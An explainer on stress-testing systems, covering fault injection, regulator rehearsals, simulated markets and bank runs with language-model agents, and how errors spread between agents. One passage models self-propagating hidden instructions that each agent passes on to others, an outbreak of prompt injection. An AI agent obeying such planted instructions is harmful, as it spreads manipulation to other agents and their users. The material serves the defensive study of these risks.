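Nobody can test every combination of components. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while 200 components form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Testers therefore have to focus on the most likely sources of trouble, such as components that share a power supply, a supplier or a model, and feedback loops with a gain close to 1.

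### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. Netflix made the practice well known around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. In a typical test, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as completed payments per minute, and predict that it will stay steady. They inject the fault for a small share of users, compare them with similar unaffected users, and stop if the measure drops below a preset limit.

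A test on the real service includes details that a copy would lack, but one that affects few users can miss faults that depend on scale. The server in the earlier example became overloaded because retries doubled its load from 80 requests a second to 160. In a test that affects 1% of users, retries would raise the load only to 80.8. The company therefore also needs a test at full load, for example on a separate copy that receives recorded traffic.

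### Rehearsals across many firms

A bank can't inject faults into its competitors, so a regulator has to organise any test of the whole market. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in November 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses how they would respond to the same sudden market shock. The Bank combined their answers to estimate the joint effect, then asked them again.

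One finding was that some funds counted on borrowing more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. For example, if three funds each plan to borrow £4 billion from the same banks, each plan looks sound alone, but the funds need £12 billion in total and will be £6 billion short if the banks would lend only £6 billion.

The firms had weeks to answer, no money at stake, and a regulator reading their answers, so the exercise is better evidence of conflicts between their plans than of how they would behave in a panic.

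### A simulated market with hundreds of trading agents

In an agent-based market simulation, each trader follows a rule, and the traders' orders determine the price. Researchers can repeat the same crash many times, changing one thing at a time. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put up to 800 simulated language-model traders into such a market.

The researchers first presented three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 108 situations and asked three times in each what they would do with 300 shares. After a fake headline about an accounting investigation, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole position. The simulated agents then bought and sold at the frequencies the models had shown, each deciding once every four minutes.

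Value traders make the price recover by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below its true value of $100. We can use this rate to check the basic results. A program that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the value traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A larger program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes sells about 733 a second, which should lower the price by about $9.17. In the simulation, it fell by 9.2%.

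With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the larger program caused a fall of 17.3%. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%, so faster models would have made the fall larger. The fake headline alone moved the price by 0.1%, but with 200 DeepSeek agents it caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, it did so in every run.

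It took more agents to crash deeper markets, but in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents still crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those accounts don't all hold the same stock or use the same model.

In Wang and Saxena's main run, with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. With that many agents, investors still ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares, because the agents sold most of the shares far below their value. As in the Flash Crash, a tester who recorded only the price would report a quick recovery and miss the investors' losses.

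The price recovery also depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. In a calm market, each share bought raises the simulated price by $0.0004, so the value traders remove 0.0004 × 80 = 3.2% of any error every second, which gives a return time of about 31 seconds. These traders never run out of money or switch off their programs, whereas many real buyers did in 2010. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how far agents could push a price than of how soon buyers would return.

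Wang and Saxena then tested three safeguards. A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the model. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check makes agents ignore any headline that a second source hasn't confirmed. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | Larger selling program |
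|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

The source check was the best protection against the headline but useless against the selling programs, so a designer who tested only one kind of disturbance would have misjudged it. It was also fragile, since the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs when the check missed half of the 400 agents. When the freeze and the loss limit were also switched on, the market did not crash in any run.

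A small change to the loss limit made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Agents that had lost 3% sold their shares, where before they had only stopped trading, and each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A test of one agent alone would probably have shown that the rule protected the agent's owner.

The exchange's price bands failed for a different reason. They didn't pause trading in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' sales took about four minutes and dragged down the five-minute average the bands depend on. The freeze worked better, but with 400 Gemini agents it also stopped trading an average of 2.4 times per hour in calm markets.

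### Simulated runs on funds and banks

Other experiments concern investors who have to decide whether to take their money out before others do. In a paper published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 made decisions. Each could redeem a share and receive 1, or stay and receive

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

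where θ (theta) measures the strength of the fund's investments and *W* is the number of other investors who redeem. The factor 1.25 reflects the cost of selling investments early. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do, so the right choice depends on what the others will do. Above about 0.77, staying is better whatever they do.

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Each kept separate estimates of what staying and redeeming were worth, and after every attempt moved the estimate for the action it had chosen 10% of the way towards the payoff. Training consisted of 25 rounds of 500,000 attempts each. When payoffs were certain, these investors coordinated well, all redeeming below a strength of about 0.56 and all staying above it.

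The investors did much worse when the fund could default and pay nothing to those who stayed. Many redeemed even when staying had the higher average payoff regardless of what the others did. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a few bad experiences make a learner avoid an option permanently. Suppose an investor values staying at 1.1 and redeeming at 1. One default lowers its estimate for staying to 0.99, so it starts to redeem, and only a random experiment can show that staying was better. The investors experimented less as training went on.

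The researchers also used 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 as investors. Default risk hardly affected their choices, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed. All had the same instructions, but they differed in what they expected the others to do. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength made them agree more. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, suggests that markets might still need tools such as circuit breakers.

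Each language-model investor decided only once, so none could react to the others' withdrawals. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) let 15 depositors decide again in each of 12 rounds. Withdrawals used up the bank's cash and then forced it to sell assets at a discount. The bank could survive if the depositors stayed, yet it failed in 77% of runs overall and in every run with four of the seven models tested.

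The same model could do well in one setting and badly in another. The bank survived all five runs with DeepSeek agents as depositors, but a company defaulted in all five runs when DeepSeek agents were the lenders deciding whether to renew its loans.

Fu and colleagues also let depositors form a coalition whose members could not withdraw without notice. This cut the bank's failure rate to 26%. Across the experiments, runs in which participants committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% where they committed 10% or less. Part of that gap may arise because more trusting models commit early and would have stayed without the commitment.

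Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was possible but not certain. This is a sensible way to compare protections, but these percentages are not estimates of the chance of a real bank run.

### How one agent's error reaches the others

Language-model agents can also spread an ordinary mistake to one another. To measure this, a tester inserts the same wrong statement into each agent's output in turn and counts how many other agents accept it.

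Suppose each of ten agents has an 80% chance of accepting an error it receives, and repeats any error it accepts. If the agents form a chain, an error by the first reaches 3.5 others on average. If nine of them exchange messages only through a central agent, an error by the central agent reaches 7.2 others on average, and an error by any of the nine reaches 5.9. But the centre is also a good place for a check. If the central agent accepts only 10% of errors, an error by any of the nine reaches an average of 0.7 others.

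Jen-tse Huang and colleagues ran such tests on six systems and four kinds of task in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025). They compared a one-way chain, a group of equals, and a hierarchy in which one agent directed two others who could also talk to each other. Faulty agents reduced the hierarchy's performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector corrected up to 96.4% of the errors. The models are now several generations old, so the ranking needs checking with current ones.

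Deliberate errors can spread like a disease if a hidden instruction tells each agent to pass it on. When an infected agent posts to a channel with ten readers and each reader obeys with probability *p*, it infects 10*p* others on average, so an outbreak can grow once *p* exceeds 10%. According to Wang and Saxena, published tests show such instructions succeeding often enough for an outbreak to grow, even against the frontier model that best resisted them in one benchmark.

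### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent simulations and sees no cascade. If the chance of a cascade in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* runs without a cascade, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If each run represents one trading day, a 1% rate would mean two or three cascades a year. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a cascade.

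The shortcut gives too high a limit when there are few runs. The exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Five runs without a failure, as in several of Fu and colleagues' experiments, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Runs also have to be independent. Wang and Saxena's 300 runs without a trading pause covered six combinations of model and number of agents, and reused the same 50 sequences of random price changes for each. This is a good way to compare combinations, because the random price changes can't explain the differences between them. But each combination had only 50 runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of about 6%.

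Repeating a simulation with independent random sequences won't correct a mistaken description of the agents that every run shares. With 800 Gemini agents, the smaller selling program crashed the market in 92% of runs. The agents' behaviour in each market situation was based on only nine answers from the real model. When Wang and Saxena randomly redrew those answers to reflect the uncertainty in such a small sample, the crash rate ranged from 0% to 100%. More runs with the original answers would have made the 92% figure more precise but would not have reduced this uncertainty.

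Testing several models helps less than it seems if they make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

A model may also recognise a test that replays a famous crisis without changing the details, and the test may then measure memory instead of judgement. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When given the original message, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and many of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of decisions.

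### What simulations leave out

An attacker with money at stake keeps trying until something works. Suppose a safeguard fails against 1% of fake headlines, a rate that 300 test runs without a failure can't rule out. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts then has about a 95% chance of getting at least one headline through. Real incentives can also make markets safer than simulations, because owners who are losing money may switch their agents off.

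Testers can only inject disturbances that somebody has thought of. AWS's designers, for example, had not planned for the invalid responses that locked users out of its support site. Asking people who didn't design the system to choose the disturbances should reveal some of these gaps, but not all.

Most simulations leave out human operators. This can make a design look worse than it is, because operators sometimes improvise a recovery, as AWS's engineers did, or better than it is, because tired operators misread screens and hesitate to order an expensive stop. An unannounced exercise gives a fairer picture than one staff have prepared for.

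Learning systems are also hard to validate because their behaviour keeps changing, as Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. A good test result may no longer apply a month later.

### Evidence to require

An evaluator should ask for:

- the written goal, the disturbances that the testers tried, and the ones they left out and why
- peak deviation, spread, return time and lost function for each test, with the worst run as well as the average
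- results with each safeguard switched off or partly failing, and the number of false stops in calm periods
- the number of independent runs, what they had in common, and the highest failure rate they can't rule out
- results with more agents, faster agents and fewer willing buyers or spare servers
- a comparison between the simulation and at least one real incident
- a timed recovery from a real backup, carried out by the staff who would be on duty
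- a list of the changes, such as a new model or supplier, after which the owner must repeat the tests
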